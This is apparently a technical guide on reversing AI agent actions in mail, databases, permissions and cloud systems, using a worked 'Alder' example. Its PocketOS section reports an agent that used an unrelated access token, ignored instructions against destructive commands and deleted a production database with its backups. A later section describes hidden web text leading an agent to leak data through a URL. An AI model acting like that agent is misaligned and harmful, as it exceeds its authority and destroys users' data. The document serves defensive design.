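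The same Gmail server has a separate tool for adding a trash or spam label to a thread. A firm that sets permissions for each tool can therefore let an agent apply ordinary labels freely but require approval to put mail in the trash.

If the agent had muted the thread instead of archiving it, the client's reply would probably have stayed out of the inbox. Google's *Mute Gmail messages* explains that replies to a muted conversation skip the inbox, with exceptions such as a message sent only to the user. Unmuting the thread later changes where future replies go. A full undo would also have to find the earlier replies and move them to the inbox, and the manager would still see them late.

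### Holding, recalling or correcting the notice

A firm can keep an agent's outgoing mail in a queue for some time before it leaves. Deleting a message from the queue is an exact undo, because no recipient has received anything. It works only if

t < h

where h is the length of the hold and t is the time between the agent's call and the request to cancel. The Alder manager noticed her mistake after an hour. Gmail's "undo send" is a hold of at most 30 seconds, which is enough to catch a wrong address that the user spots at once but would not have stopped the notice to the client. To be sure of stopping it, the firm would have needed a hold of well over an hour.

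A long hold delays every message, including the correct ones. If an agent sends a client three messages while agreeing on a date, a one-hour hold adds three hours to the conversation. Some messages become useless, such as a warning that a meeting starts in ten minutes. A firm could hold only mail to outsiders, or let the user release an urgent message by hand. It could also release mail when the task finishes instead of after a fixed time, as AtomicFaaS did with its booking emails. This usually shortens the wait, but it only helps when an error makes the task fail visibly, and closing Alder appeared to succeed.

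The queue also has to report each message's status to the agent accurately. If the tool reports a held message as "sent", the agent may tell the manager that the client knows about the closure, or act on that assumption itself. A message may also leave just as a request to cancel it arrives, so the queue should process the send and the cancellation one after the other and report which came first.

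Recall deletes a delivered message from the recipients' mailboxes, so it requires a system that controls those mailboxes. Exchange Online can recall messages sent to recipients in the sender's own organisation, including, depending on the settings, messages they have already read. Recall could remove the Alder notice from the project team's mailboxes but not from the client's. Even within the team, somebody may already have read the notice, seen its first line on a phone or forwarded it to a supplier, and recall cannot undo that.

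A correction leaves the original email in place and adds a second message, for example to explain that only the first phase of Alder has ended. It works for any recipient, but it does not prevent the disclosure either. If the notice had contained the firm's profit margin, a correction could only ask the client to ignore it. Of these methods, only a hold can keep the information from reaching the recipients.

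When an email needs a correction, the catalogue entry can set the recipients from the journal's record of the original message, so that the correction goes to exactly the people who got the notice. A model could draft the wording, which no entry can supply in advance because it depends on what was wrong. Sending the correction also has no inverse, which is a good reason to have the manager read the draft first.

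OpenWork Labs tells agents never to automatically retry a label change whose outcome is uncertain. The rule matters more for sending email, since repeating a label change is usually harmless.

### Forwarding rules

A filter is a rule that a mail service applies to each matching message, for example to label it or forward it to another address. The agent creates the filter with one call, and the journal has one record, but the effects accumulate until somebody removes the filter.

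Suppose that, while closing Alder, the agent creates a rule that forwards all mail containing the word "Alder" to the client's office. Over the next hour, the rule forwards five messages, including one in which Tomas and the manager discuss what to charge for the second phase. Deleting the rule is the inverse of creating it. This restores the mailbox's list of rules exactly and stops further forwarding, but the client still has the five messages.

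The undo should therefore delete the rule and list the messages that matched it while it was active, so that the manager knows what the client has seen. If the server logs outgoing mail, that log is a better source than a mailbox search, because somebody may have since deleted one of the five messages. IMAP has a marker for forwarded messages, `$Forwarded`, but the mail program sets it, so messages that a server forwards automatically may lack it. The IETF recommends that programs never clear this marker. A rollback that restored all the old flags would go against that recommendation and remove evidence of the disclosure.

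A filter that only labels or archives mail is easier to undo, since the affected messages are still in the mailbox. But the prior state captured when the agent creates the filter cannot include these messages, because they have not arrived yet. The software would have to record each message as the filter acts on it, or search for matches later and guess which labels came from the filter.

Google's *Gmail API overview* explains that users must register a forwarding address, and its ownership must be verified, before any filter can use it. This would not have stopped the firm from forwarding mail to a client who had confirmed the address, but it is a good point at which to require the manager's approval. If the agent registered the address as well as creating the filter, the undo should remove both, because another filter could use an address that remains registered.

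### A mail server that can go back in time

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe a mail server that can undo almost anything that happens to it. They built it for the people who run mail systems, who might install a faulty update or set up a spam filter that throws away good mail. An ordinary backup would bring back the old state but lose all the mail and all the users' changes since then. Their system keeps these through a procedure in three steps:

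1. Rewind: the system restores a snapshot of the whole server, including its operating system, from before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the problem in any way she likes, for example by correcting the spam filter.
3. Replay: the system repeats everything that users and incoming mail did in the meantime, this time on the repaired server.

To make replay possible, a separate program between the users and the mail server records each action as one of 13 "verbs". One verb is for delivering a message, and the other 12 correspond to IMAP operations such as fetching a message, setting a flag or renaming a folder. A verb records what the user asked for rather than what the server did, so if a faulty filter discarded a message, the log still contains its delivery. On replay, the message goes through the corrected filter.

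The verbs come from a list fixed in advance, and none has an inverse. Brown and Patterson used snapshots to go backwards because an inverse operation assumes that the original operation worked properly, and on a faulty server it may not have. They used the verbs only to go forwards, by replaying them. Their system runs the same code for replay as for everyday mail, so that bugs show up before an emergency.

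Changing identifiers were a problem here too, since a message might have a different UID after the repair. So the system writes its own permanent identifier into each message's header when the message arrives, and translates that identifier into the current UID during replay. Folders have no such header, so a small database tracks their names.

Replay can contradict what users have already seen. For example, the corrected filter may remove a message that a user read on Monday. The system compares what each user saw with what the replay produces. If something is missing or different, it adds a message to the user's mailbox with an apology, a description of the change and the reason for it. It ignores new messages and changes to content nobody had seen, because these are usually benefits of the repair. If the replay changes a message that a user had read and then deleted, the system can cancel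 the deletion and let the user decide whether to delete it. If a message belongs in a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute inside a folder called "Lost&Found".

Brown and Patterson's system also delays one kind of outgoing message, the bounce, which is the final notice of failure a mail server sends when it cannot deliver a message. The system typically holds the bounce for four hours and immediately sends the sender a provisional notice that the server will keep trying. If the operator repairs the server within that time, the message arrives after all. Once the bounce has gone out, the replay does not deliver the message, because the sender may already have reacted, for example by telephoning the recipient.

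Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated load of 10,000 users. It added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail, and three weeks of logs fitted on a 120-gigabyte disk. Rewinding took almost 10 minutes, mainly because their storage could not restore an old snapshot without destroying later ones, so they copied files instead. A restore that could not be reversed took 8 seconds. The system replayed 8.8 verbs per second, compared with 6.7 arriving per second at peak load. At those rates, undoing one busy hour would take about 10 minutes to rewind and 46 to replay, though modern equipment would be much faster. During this time, users can read their mail but not change anything, and new deliveries wait.

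These measurements do not show whether operators recover better with such a tool. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested an undo and redo tool for email with human participants. They found that it improved dependability, but that some of its behaviour needed improvement.

The design could in principle undo an agent's work in a mailbox. During the repair step, the operator can delete the agent's verbs from the log. Replaying everyone else's would then produce a state close to the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, which is what the Alder manager wants. However, the log identifies IMAP actions by user name, so the agent would need its own login to be distinguishable from the manager. Rewinding a whole server for one archived thread would also be excessive, and Brown and Patterson left undo for single users to future work. They ruled out unsending mail, so even this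 server could not have recalled the notice to Alder's client.

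## Databases, settings, access rights and cloud resources

A database row, a setting and a permission are all stored values. As with a text file, software can usually save the old value before the agent's call and write it back afterwards. But other programs and people are affected by a wrong value until it is restored. A backup program may delete files because of a wrong setting, and a colleague may be unable to work because of a wrong permission. Deleting a machine or disk in a cloud account is harder to undo, because the customer cannot write it back and can only ask the provider for another one.

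### Entries for system actions

| Action | Inverse | What to capture | Residue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update a database row | Write the old values back if the row still holds the agent's values | The row's key, and the old and new values | Changes that automatic rules made in other tables |
| Create a table | Drop it if nobody has used it | Whether a table of that name already existed | Internal records, such as a counter |
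| Change a configuration value | Write the old value back, or remove the setting if there was none | The old value, or the fact that there was none | Whatever programs did under the wrong value |
| Start a service | Stop it | Whether it was already running | Jobs it carried out in the meantime |
| Stop a service | Start it | Whether it was running, and which other services stopped with it | A new process, lost memory and logs, missed requests |
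| Install a package | Remove it and put back the old versions of other packages | The name and version of every installed package | Settings files, user accounts, converted data |
| Grant a right | Restore the earlier role, or none | The earlier role and where it came from | Whatever the person read, copied or passed on |
| Revoke a right | Grant the earlier role again | The same | Work that the person missed |
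| Create a cloud resource | Delete it | Its identifier, and those of anything created with it | A charge for the time it existed |
| Delete a cloud resource | Cancel the deletion if the provider delays it; otherwise create a replacement from a snapshot | The data, the full configuration, and everything that refers to the resource | A new identifier and address, lost logs, missing recent data |

Waghmare and Sufi tested the two database actions but not permission changes or production systems. The other entries are based on how such systems usually behave, so a firm should test them on disposable objects first.

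### Reversing a committed update

In SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi tried four scenarios for updating a row and four for creating a table. They ran each scenario on two small databases and got the same result on both.

| Action | What happened next | Undo | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update a row | Nothing | `ROLLBACK` command | Failed, because no transaction was open |
| Update a row | Nothing | Conditional reverse update | Old value restored |
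| Update a row | Someone edited another row | Conditional reverse update | Old value restored, other edit kept |
| Update a row | Someone edited the same row | Conditional reverse update | Nothing written, later value kept |
| Create a table | Nothing | Drop the table | Original state restored |
| Create a table with automatic numbering | Nothing | Drop the table | An empty internal table remained |
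| Create a table | Someone added a row | Drop the table | Original state restored, later row lost |
| Create a table | Someone added a row | Drop only if unchanged | Table and row kept |

A conditional reverse update writes the old value only if the row still contains what the agent put there. Suppose the engineering firm has a table of projects, and the agent changed the status of Alder, which is project 17, from "active" to "closed". The undo is:

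```sql
UPDATE projects
SET status = 'active'
WHERE id = 17
  AND status = 'closed';
```

The database returns the number of rows the statement changed. If the number is 1, the undo worked. If it is 0, somebody has changed the status or deleted the row, so the software should leave the table unchanged and report the conflict. Without the last line, the statement would overwrite any later status. Here too, Waghmare and Sufi did not test edits made during the undo, but the condition should still work then, because the database checks and writes the row in a single step.

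If the agent emptied a field, a condition such as `status = NULL` does not work. SQL represents an empty field with the special value `NULL`, and a comparison with `= NULL` is never true. The undo would change no rows, making it look as if somebody else had edited the project. In SQLite, the condition can be written as `status IS NULL` instead.

To undo an update of many rows, the software needs a record of each row it changed. Suppose 12 projects are paused and 200 are already closed, and the agent closes all the paused ones with a single statement. The apparent inverse, which sets every closed project to "paused", would change 212 rows, so the software has to save the keys of the 12 rows before the update. It should read those keys in the same transaction as the update, or somebody might pause a thirteenth project between the two steps.

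Some databases also have triggers, which are rules that run when a row changes. If a trigger emails the client whenever a project's status changes, undoing the change will send a second email. The entry has to list such triggers because the update statement doesn't show them.

To drop a table safely, the software has to check that the table is still empty and drop it within one transaction that keeps other writers out. If the agent added rows, the software has to compare the contents with its journal instead. It also has to check that the agent created the table, because `CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS` succeeds even when the table already exists, and dropping it would then destroy older data.

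Waghmare and Sufi count table creation as compensable, not restorable, because automatic numbering leaves an internal table behind. Other counters can leave a more visible trace. If the agent adds invoice 1001 and the undo deletes it, the next invoice will be number 1002, and an accountant may have to explain the gap. Turning the counter back would be worse if the agent had already sent invoice 1001, because two customers could then hold invoices with the same number.

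### Settings, services and packages

Changing Alder's backup retention back to 90 restores the setting, but not any backups that the firm's software deleted while the setting was 0. If the software deletes old backups at 2 a.m., nothing is lost if the manager asks for the undo the afternoon before. If she waits until morning, all the backups from the past 90 days may be gone.

The new retention setting may also prevent the firm from undoing another of the agent's actions. The agent deleted the volume `alder-data`, which the firm could replace from a backup, but the new setting can destroy that backup. Both actions look recoverable when judged separately, because the journal contains the number 90 and a backup exists. The entry for deleting a volume should therefore require a copy that the agent's other changes cannot remove.

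If an agent adds a line for a setting that had no value before, the undo should delete the line rather than write in the default value. Suppose Alder had no retention setting of its own and used the firm's default of 30 days. Writing 30 would give the right result today, but if the firm later raised the default to 60, Alder would stay at 30. Many programs read their settings only when they start, so the undo may have to restart or reload a program before the old value takes effect.

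Starting a stopped service brings back the program but not the contents of its memory. Users may have to log in again, and unfinished jobs or logs that existed only in memory are lost. The new process also reads the current settings file, which somebody may have edited since the old process started. On Linux, stopping one service can stop others that depend on it. Starting the first again does not necessarily start the others, so the entry records which services were running.

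Starting a program by mistake can be harder to reverse than stopping one. If somebody deliberately stopped a mail program because its queue was full of faulty messages, and an agent restarts it, the program will send them. Stopping it again holds back only the messages still in the queue.

Removing a package often leaves behind other software that was installed with it. Suppose installing a drawing program upgrades a shared library from version 1 to version 2, which can break the firm's billing program because it uses version 1. Removing the drawing program leaves version 2 in place, so the billing program may stay broken. With a saved list of the earlier versions, the undo can reinstall version 1 if the supplier still offers it. But if the new version of a database program has converted the firm's data to a new format, the old version may be unable to read it.

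### Marta's access

Suppose the agent revoked Marta's editing rights at 2 p.m. and the undo restored them at 3 p.m. At 2:20 she tried to correct a figure in the project's budget, and the workspace blocked the edit. She can correct it now, but the client may already have downloaded the budget with the wrong figure. Marta may also have missed a colleague's question, because the workspace stopped sending her notifications while her rights were revoked.

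Software cannot reverse the lost hour, but it can compensate for part of it. The workspace may have logged the requests it refused and the comments that appeared during that hour, and the undo can send Marta a list of them.

The journal should also record how Marta got her role. If she had it through the group "engineers" and the agent removed her from that group, she has probably lost access to other workspaces too. Granting her a role directly in the Alder workspace would restore her access there, but not to the others. She would also keep the direct role if she later left the engineering team.

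Revoking access that was granted by mistake does not undo any disclosure that has already happened. Suppose the agent should have shared one report with the client but made the client a viewer of the whole workspace. Removing the client an hour later prevents further reading, but the client may already have read or downloaded other files. If the log lists the files the client opened, the firm can decide what to do about each one, such as changing a password it contained.

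If the agent had made the client an editor, the client might also have invited colleagues or created a public link to a file. Those permissions can remain after the client's own access is removed, so the undo procedure must include a check for them. Some services also let users who are already logged in keep their access until the session expires. Restoring access quickly limits the harm of revoking it by mistake, but removing access that was granted by mistake may come too late, because somebody can copy a whole folder within the first minute.

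### Recreating a deleted resource

Suppose the firm's provider took its last snapshot of `alder-data` at 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the volume at 2 p.m. If an instrument had been adding one measurement a minute, a new volume made from the snapshot will lack 720 measurements. It will also have a new identifier, even if the firm gives it the old name.

Other parts of the cloud account still refer to the old volume's identifier. The machine that used the volume will report an error, which somebody will probably notice. A backup schedule may just find nothing to copy, so the new volume could go without backups until someone needs one. The new volume may also lack the old one's permissions.

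A replacement machine often gets a new network address. If the client's firewall admits only the old address, the connection fails. The provider may also give the old address to another customer, who would then receive any data that programs still send to it. The undo therefore has to create the machine and also find and update every reference to the old address. The cloud planner built by Weber and colleagues avoided much of this work by keeping deleted machines until the administrator committed the changes.

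An ordinary update can also include a hidden deletion. Mishra (2026), in *Give Your AI Agent an Undo Button for AWS State*, describes a test with LocalStack, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud on a developer's own machine. After a one-line change to a sample application, the deployment succeeded but all the stored records were gone. An agent noticed the loss and restored the records by loading a snapshot of the whole imitation cloud. Loading a snapshot also removes every resource created since it was taken. The demonstration comes from the company that sells LocalStack, and the method depends on having the entire cloud in one program that can be copied.

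Replacement is one common cause of such losses. Programmers often describe the cloud resources they want in a text file, and a deployment tool makes the account match the file. If the tool cannot change a property of an existing resource, it may create a new resource and delete the old one. Many of these tools can list their planned changes before making them, so an entry for "deploy" can check the list and treat each replacement as a deletion.

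### Marking now, removing later

Delayed deletion, also known as soft deletion, lets an undo restore a resource without recreating it. The service marks the resource as deleted, stops programs from using it, and removes it only after a set time. Until then, clearing the mark restores the resource with its data, identifier and settings intact.

A database can make the deletion of single rows reversible. The agent marks a customer as deleted by setting a column such as `deleted_at` to the current time, and the undo clears the column. Every query then has to ignore marked rows, and a separate program deletes them after a delay. The agent should not have permission to run that program or shorten the delay.

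The resource needs to become unusable at once, so that a mistake causes a failure while people can still reverse it. If programs could go on using a marked volume, nobody would notice the mistake until the final removal.

As with held email, the undo has to come before the delay ends. Two days would have been plenty for the Alder manager, but not for a deletion on a Friday evening that nobody notices until Monday. During the delay, the firm usually pays for the storage, and personal data it meant to erase still exists. An agent that deletes files to free space may find no space freed and delete more. The tool should therefore report the resource as "scheduled for deletion" and give the date.

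Railway, a company that hosts other firms' programs and databases, now delays all deletions of this kind by 48 hours. According to a summary of Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, the company manages the delay with Temporal, software for running long processes reliably. The waiting period has to survive crashes, or the resource might be deleted early or not at all after a restart.

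The delay applies only to actions that the service recognises as deletions. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer had deleted the tables inside a database. Railway's staff replied that this was very different from deleting the volume. The volume still existed, and from outside the database the command looked like any other change to its contents. The staff made a similar distinction in *Production Data Loss*, a thread by muckenhammer-create (2026). A customer who deletes a volume is emailed a link to restore it, but wiping a volume does not carry this protection.

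For mistakes inside a database, Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously saves the database's write-ahead log. The customer can choose any moment in the saved period, such as just before a table was dropped, and Railway restores the data as of that moment into a second database. The current database stays as it is, so the customer can copy the lost rows back without losing later work.

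An ordinary backup helps only if it contains the data. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a Railway customer identified as mycal2 repeatedly got empty volumes when restoring backups. Railway's staff found that the rows had disappeared before the oldest backup was made, so every backup was a copy of an empty database. They rebuilt the records from deleted data, but a catalogue entry could hardly guarantee such a recovery. An entry should therefore include a test that the backup contains what the undo will need, as well as a check that the backup exists.

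### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Railway, which hosted the database, published its own a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

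The two accounts agree on the main events. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met a mismatch in login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with a volume's identifier. Railway immediately deleted the volume, which belonged to the production system.

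The same request removed access to the volume's backups. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, suggests that the agent deleted the backups in a separate step, but Crane describes a single call and says that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backups, making them look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site.

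The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars. The restored database also no longer matched the records of the payment company Stripe, which was still charging some new customers who were missing from the database.

Accounts differ on how much data came back. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months' data. But *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.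 Techzine's version closely matches Crane's first post, so it probably describes the situation before the recovery. The evidence for a full recovery comes from the two companies, but Crane had contacted lawyers only a day or so earlier and had little reason to exaggerate Railway's success.

Crane and Cooper both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact. For PocketOS's customers, the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within 10 minutes of the deletion, but more than a day later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The backups existed throughout, but PocketOS had no operation it could run to restore them.

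Human users have made this mistake too. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer reports deleting the wrong production volume with the same request eleven days earlier.

### Which fields would have stopped it

Here is how a catalogue entry for `volumeDelete` might have applied to the PocketOS call.

| Field | Correct content before the incident | Effect on the call |
| --- | --- | --- |
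| Inverse | None that the customer could run | Refuse, or ask a person |
| Prior state to capture | A recent backup stored outside the volume | Refuse, because the newest one available was three months old |
| Preconditions for the action | The volume belongs to the environment named in the task | Refuse, because the task concerned staging and the volume was in production |
| Authority | Permission to delete volumes, given for this task | Refuse, because PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains |
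| Time limit | None for this request; 48 hours for a deletion on the dashboard | Refuse, if the entry distinguishes the two |

Any of these fields would have been enough, but a wrong time limit could have made matters worse. Before the incident, Railway delayed deletions made on its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through `volumeDelete`. Somebody who read about that delay and wrote it into the entry for `volumeDelete` would have declared a permanent deletion reversible. A recovery drill on a disposable volume would have exposed the error and shown that deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

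The entry's author could not have relied on Railway's support for accurate information either. Ten days before the incident, an automated reply to mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, stated that Railway had no snapshots of its own beyond the backups that customers set up. Abdelwahab's account of the disaster backups contradicts this. An entry based on the reply would have understated what could be recovered, which is the safer mistake.

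A more serious problem is that the agent would probably never have consulted the entry. It wrote its own web request to delete the volume and sent it with a general command instead of using a dedicated deletion tool, so a catalogue that covers only named tools would have missed the deletion. Crane says the agent also ignored written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, which is why he wants services to enforce such limits themselves.

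Authority is the easiest of the five fields for the service to enforce, whatever route the agent takes. If the token had been valid only for web domains, Railway would have rejected the request. Crane says that Railway offered no such tokens. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that this option was not obvious when they created a token. As he describes them, these limits restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume, but one limited to production might have, even if it was created only to manage domains.

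Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to `volumeDelete` and also delays the deletion of backups. The delays still apply even if an agent finds a powerful token and bypasses the tools meant for it. Prisma, which makes database software for programmers, left the database reset command out of version 8. That removes one easy way to destroy data, but an agent with the database password can still send the deletion command directly.

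## Where reversal cannot be guaranteed, and what to do before acting

Neither a catalogue nor a model can supply an inverse that doesn't exist. When an action has no dependable inverse, the important decision comes before the call, while software can still delay it, ask for confirmation, refuse it or replace it with something safer. That decision depends on why an undo would fail.

### Seven ways for an undo to fail

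| Why the undo fails | Example | What would have helped beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody has seen the information | The client has read the notice that Alder has ended | Holding the message |
| The data is gone and no copy exists | The agent deletes `alder-data`, which has no snapshot | A tested copy stored elsewhere |
| Nobody recorded the earlier state | The agent closes a browser tab that contains a half-written reply | Copying the text first |
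| Recovery needs another party | The agent pays the wrong supplier, and only the supplier can return the money | A person checking the payee |
| The time limit has passed | A hotel room was free to cancel until 6 p.m., and the manager notices the mistake at 7 | A review before the deadline |
| Another program has reacted | The agent sets a stock count to 0 by mistake, and a purchasing program orders 500 units | Pausing the purchasing program during the edit |
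| Each step is reversible but the whole is not | The agent makes an empty folder public and then moves the salary list into it | Checking each call against the earlier ones |

Some of these failures may still be reversible with another party's help. The supplier may return the money, and the firm may be able to cancel the order for 500 units, but nobody can make the client forget the notice. The 15 errors that Dokme and colleagues proved unfixable also needed another party to reverse them. The agent's tools had no operation that removed the effect, but the program's developer presumably could have done so.

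*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, divides this list in two, calling a side effect irreversible if the software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. This test is easy to apply, but it puts a payment that the supplier will return after a phone call in the same category as a leaked password. A firm may well want an agent to handle the two differently, and Waghmare and Sufi's five classes separate them.

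### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

If every step in a sequence has an exact inverse, running the inverses in reverse order restores the original state. When a sequence of supposedly reversible steps cannot be undone, either somebody labelled a step as reversible when it wasn't in the state where it ran, or something else happened between the steps and the undo.

The salary list shows the labelling problem. Moving a file to a private folder is reversible, but moving it to a public folder, with the same tool and the same kind of arguments, discloses it. Checking only the call cannot reveal the difference, because the difference is in the folder's permissions, which an earlier call changed.

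Timing can cause the same result. Suppose an agent moves a report to the trash and then sets the trash to empty itself every hour instead of every 30 days. The firm can reverse either step at first, but if nobody does so within the hour, another program destroys the report.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* argues for checks that account for an agent's earlier actions in the session. For example, a firm could let an agent message outsiders only until it has read confidential material. Most existing authorization software evaluates each request separately and cannot express such a rule directly.

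### When reading sends data out

An agent that only reads web pages can still leave something to undo, because fetching a page sends its address to the website, and the address can contain data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless put fetching a web page in the same effect-free class as reading a file.

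Suppose a web page contains hidden text instructing the agent to open another page on the same site and add Alder's profit margin to the end of the address. The agent then makes what looks like an ordinary read request. Even if the page doesn't exist, the site's log now contains the margin, and whoever planted the text can read it there. Nothing has changed in the firm's own systems, so comparing their state before and after the call would not reveal the leak.

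Search queries can leak information in the same way. Whether a read is harmless depends on where the request goes, what it contains and what the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi label the tool that fetches web pages as having no effect, but they add a "session guard" that can override the label. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all of that call's destinations are on an approved list.

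OpenAI uses a narrower check, called Safe Url, in its browser and research products. It is meant to detect requests that would send a third party information the assistant learned in the conversation. The product then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. This should interrupt users less often than the session guard does, but it may miss information the agent has reworded or encoded.

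### Closing a browser tab

Even for a simple action such as closing a tab, the right label can depend on details that the tool call doesn't contain. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by entering two invented drafts in a web form, closing the tab without sending them, and trying to recover the text in Chromium, Firefox and Safari.

The form came in five versions. Four used a plain text box and differed in what the page saved. One saved nothing, and one used session storage, which the browser normally keeps only for that tab. The other two used local storage, which the browser keeps for the site after the tab closes. One of these saved every edit, and the other saved only the first. The fifth version used a rich-text editor, which allows bold type and headings, and saved nothing.

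| What the page saved | Page opened afresh, any browser | Closed tab restored, Chromium and Firefox | Closed tab restored, Safari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, plain text box | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Text in session storage | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Every edit in local storage | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| First edit in local storage | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
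| Nothing, rich-text editor | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Both drafts gave the same results, and so did a repeat of the whole test. For the plain text boxes, Waghmare and Sufi also tested a browser restart in Chromium and Firefox. Only what the page had put in local storage survived, and only with the same user profile.

Closing a tab does not fit any single class. Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists it as hard to recover, and Sufi's review put one of the two tools that close tabs in the irreversible class. Yet restoring the tab recovered the whole draft in several of the cases. An accurate entry would have to name the browser, the type of editor and the method of recovery. It would probably be easier for the software to copy the visible text before closing the tab, although pasting it back might lose some formatting.

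The browsers themselves may not have caused the difference, because Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its normal menus but ran the other two through automation software without a visible window. They also did not test drafts that a website saves on its own server, as many web mail services do.

### How common irreversible actions are

The draft registry lists 115 of the 203 tools that have an effect (57 per cent) as irreversible. This counts tools, not calls, so it doesn't show how often agents do something irreversible. It also depends on draft labels that Sufi's own review often disputed.

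Figures from actual use are much lower. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents. According to a summary by Cosmic, a content-management software company, the report found that 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible and 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives messages to outside recipients as an example of an irreversible action.

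The two figures are closer than they look, because Anthropic's includes actions that only read. Counted the same way, the registry's share is 115 of all 536 tools, or 21 per cent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what people use agents for. Software engineering accounted for about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data, and much of that work is reading and editing files.

A share of 0.8 per cent can still matter over a long task. If each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in 100 actions would be

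1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Real actions aren't independent, since an agent that sends one message may well send several. The share also doesn't distinguish messages the user wanted from those she didn't.

### The reversibility ratio of a task

Zhai and colleagues propose a measure that a firm can calculate before the agent starts. The reversibility ratio of a task T is

ρ(T) = (available tools that are effect-free or exactly reversible) / (all available tools)

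Suppose the software handling the six Alder actions saves the prior state wherever that is enough to undo an action, but nobody has a snapshot of the volume. Moving the folder, editing the settings, archiving the thread and revoking Marta's role then count as reversible. Zhai and colleagues would call the notice compensable and the deletion irreversible, so the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The ratio is easy to calculate because it measures the set of tools, but this also makes it easy to misread. If the firm gave the agent six more read-only tools, the ratio would rise to 10/12, or 0.83, but the deletion would be as dangerous as before. Zhai and colleagues use the ratio to derive that at least (1 − ρ) × n of n actions are expected to have an unavoidable cost. That does not follow in general, because an agent may not use all its tools equally often.

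They tested the ratio on three simulated jobs: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. As soon as the agent had done something it could compensate for but not undo, the user made a new request that contradicted that action. In one run, the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner and the user then asked for an outdoor barbecue. A language model scored the final result from 1 to 5.

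The table compares three agents, all using DeepSeek-V3. The first was given the change from the start. The second used Zhai and colleagues' method, the Revision Absorber. It goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action, compensates for what followed and makes a new plan. The third agent reversed or compensated for everything it could and started again.

| Reversibility ratio | Knew from the start | Revision Absorber | Full restart |
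| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.93 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.67 |

Scores generally fell as the ratio fell, even for the agent that never had to undo anything, so undoing doesn't explain all of the decline. The gap between the Revision Absorber and that agent is a fairer measure of how much the late change lowered scores. It was 0.19 points at a ratio of 1.00, 0.77 at 0.75, 0.68 at 0.50 and 0.44 at 0.25. Zhai and colleagues write that the gap was 0.87 at the lowest ratio, but their table contradicts this.

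In these results, most of the harm came with the first few tools that lacked an exact inverse, and removing more exact inverses did not widen the gap further. This makes sense because the user in the test always contradicted a compensable action if the agent had taken one. For a firm, whether the agent has already done something it cannot undo probably matters more than what share of its tools could do such things.

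### Holding the action

The simplest way to handle an action that may not be reversible is to delay it. Zhai and colleagues recommend arranging work so that irreversible steps come last. In the Alder example, the agent could have moved the folder, edited the settings and archived the thread first, and shown the manager the result before sending the notice and deleting the volume. When she saw the result, she might have noticed that the agent had closed the whole project.

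*Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives a related reason to wait: an early irreversible action leaves fewer ways to correct mistakes later. If an agent finds an error in a price before sending it to the client, it can simply correct the number, but after the price is sent, any fix must also include an explanation to the client.

Some steps cannot wait because later steps need their results. For example, an agent cannot put the flight number in a travel plan before it has booked the flight.

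Software can sometimes delay an action's effects while the agent continues working. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* describes a design that buffers reversible calls in memory, then commits them if the operation succeeds and passes an audit, and otherwise discards them. Irreversible calls follow a separate procedure.

### Asking a person

Asking works best when the person knows something that the agent doesn't, as the Alder manager did. It also costs time, so it is worth doing only for some calls. Let p be the chance that the call is a mistake, q the chance that the person would notice, L the loss that no undo could recover, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking then pays if

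p × q × L > c

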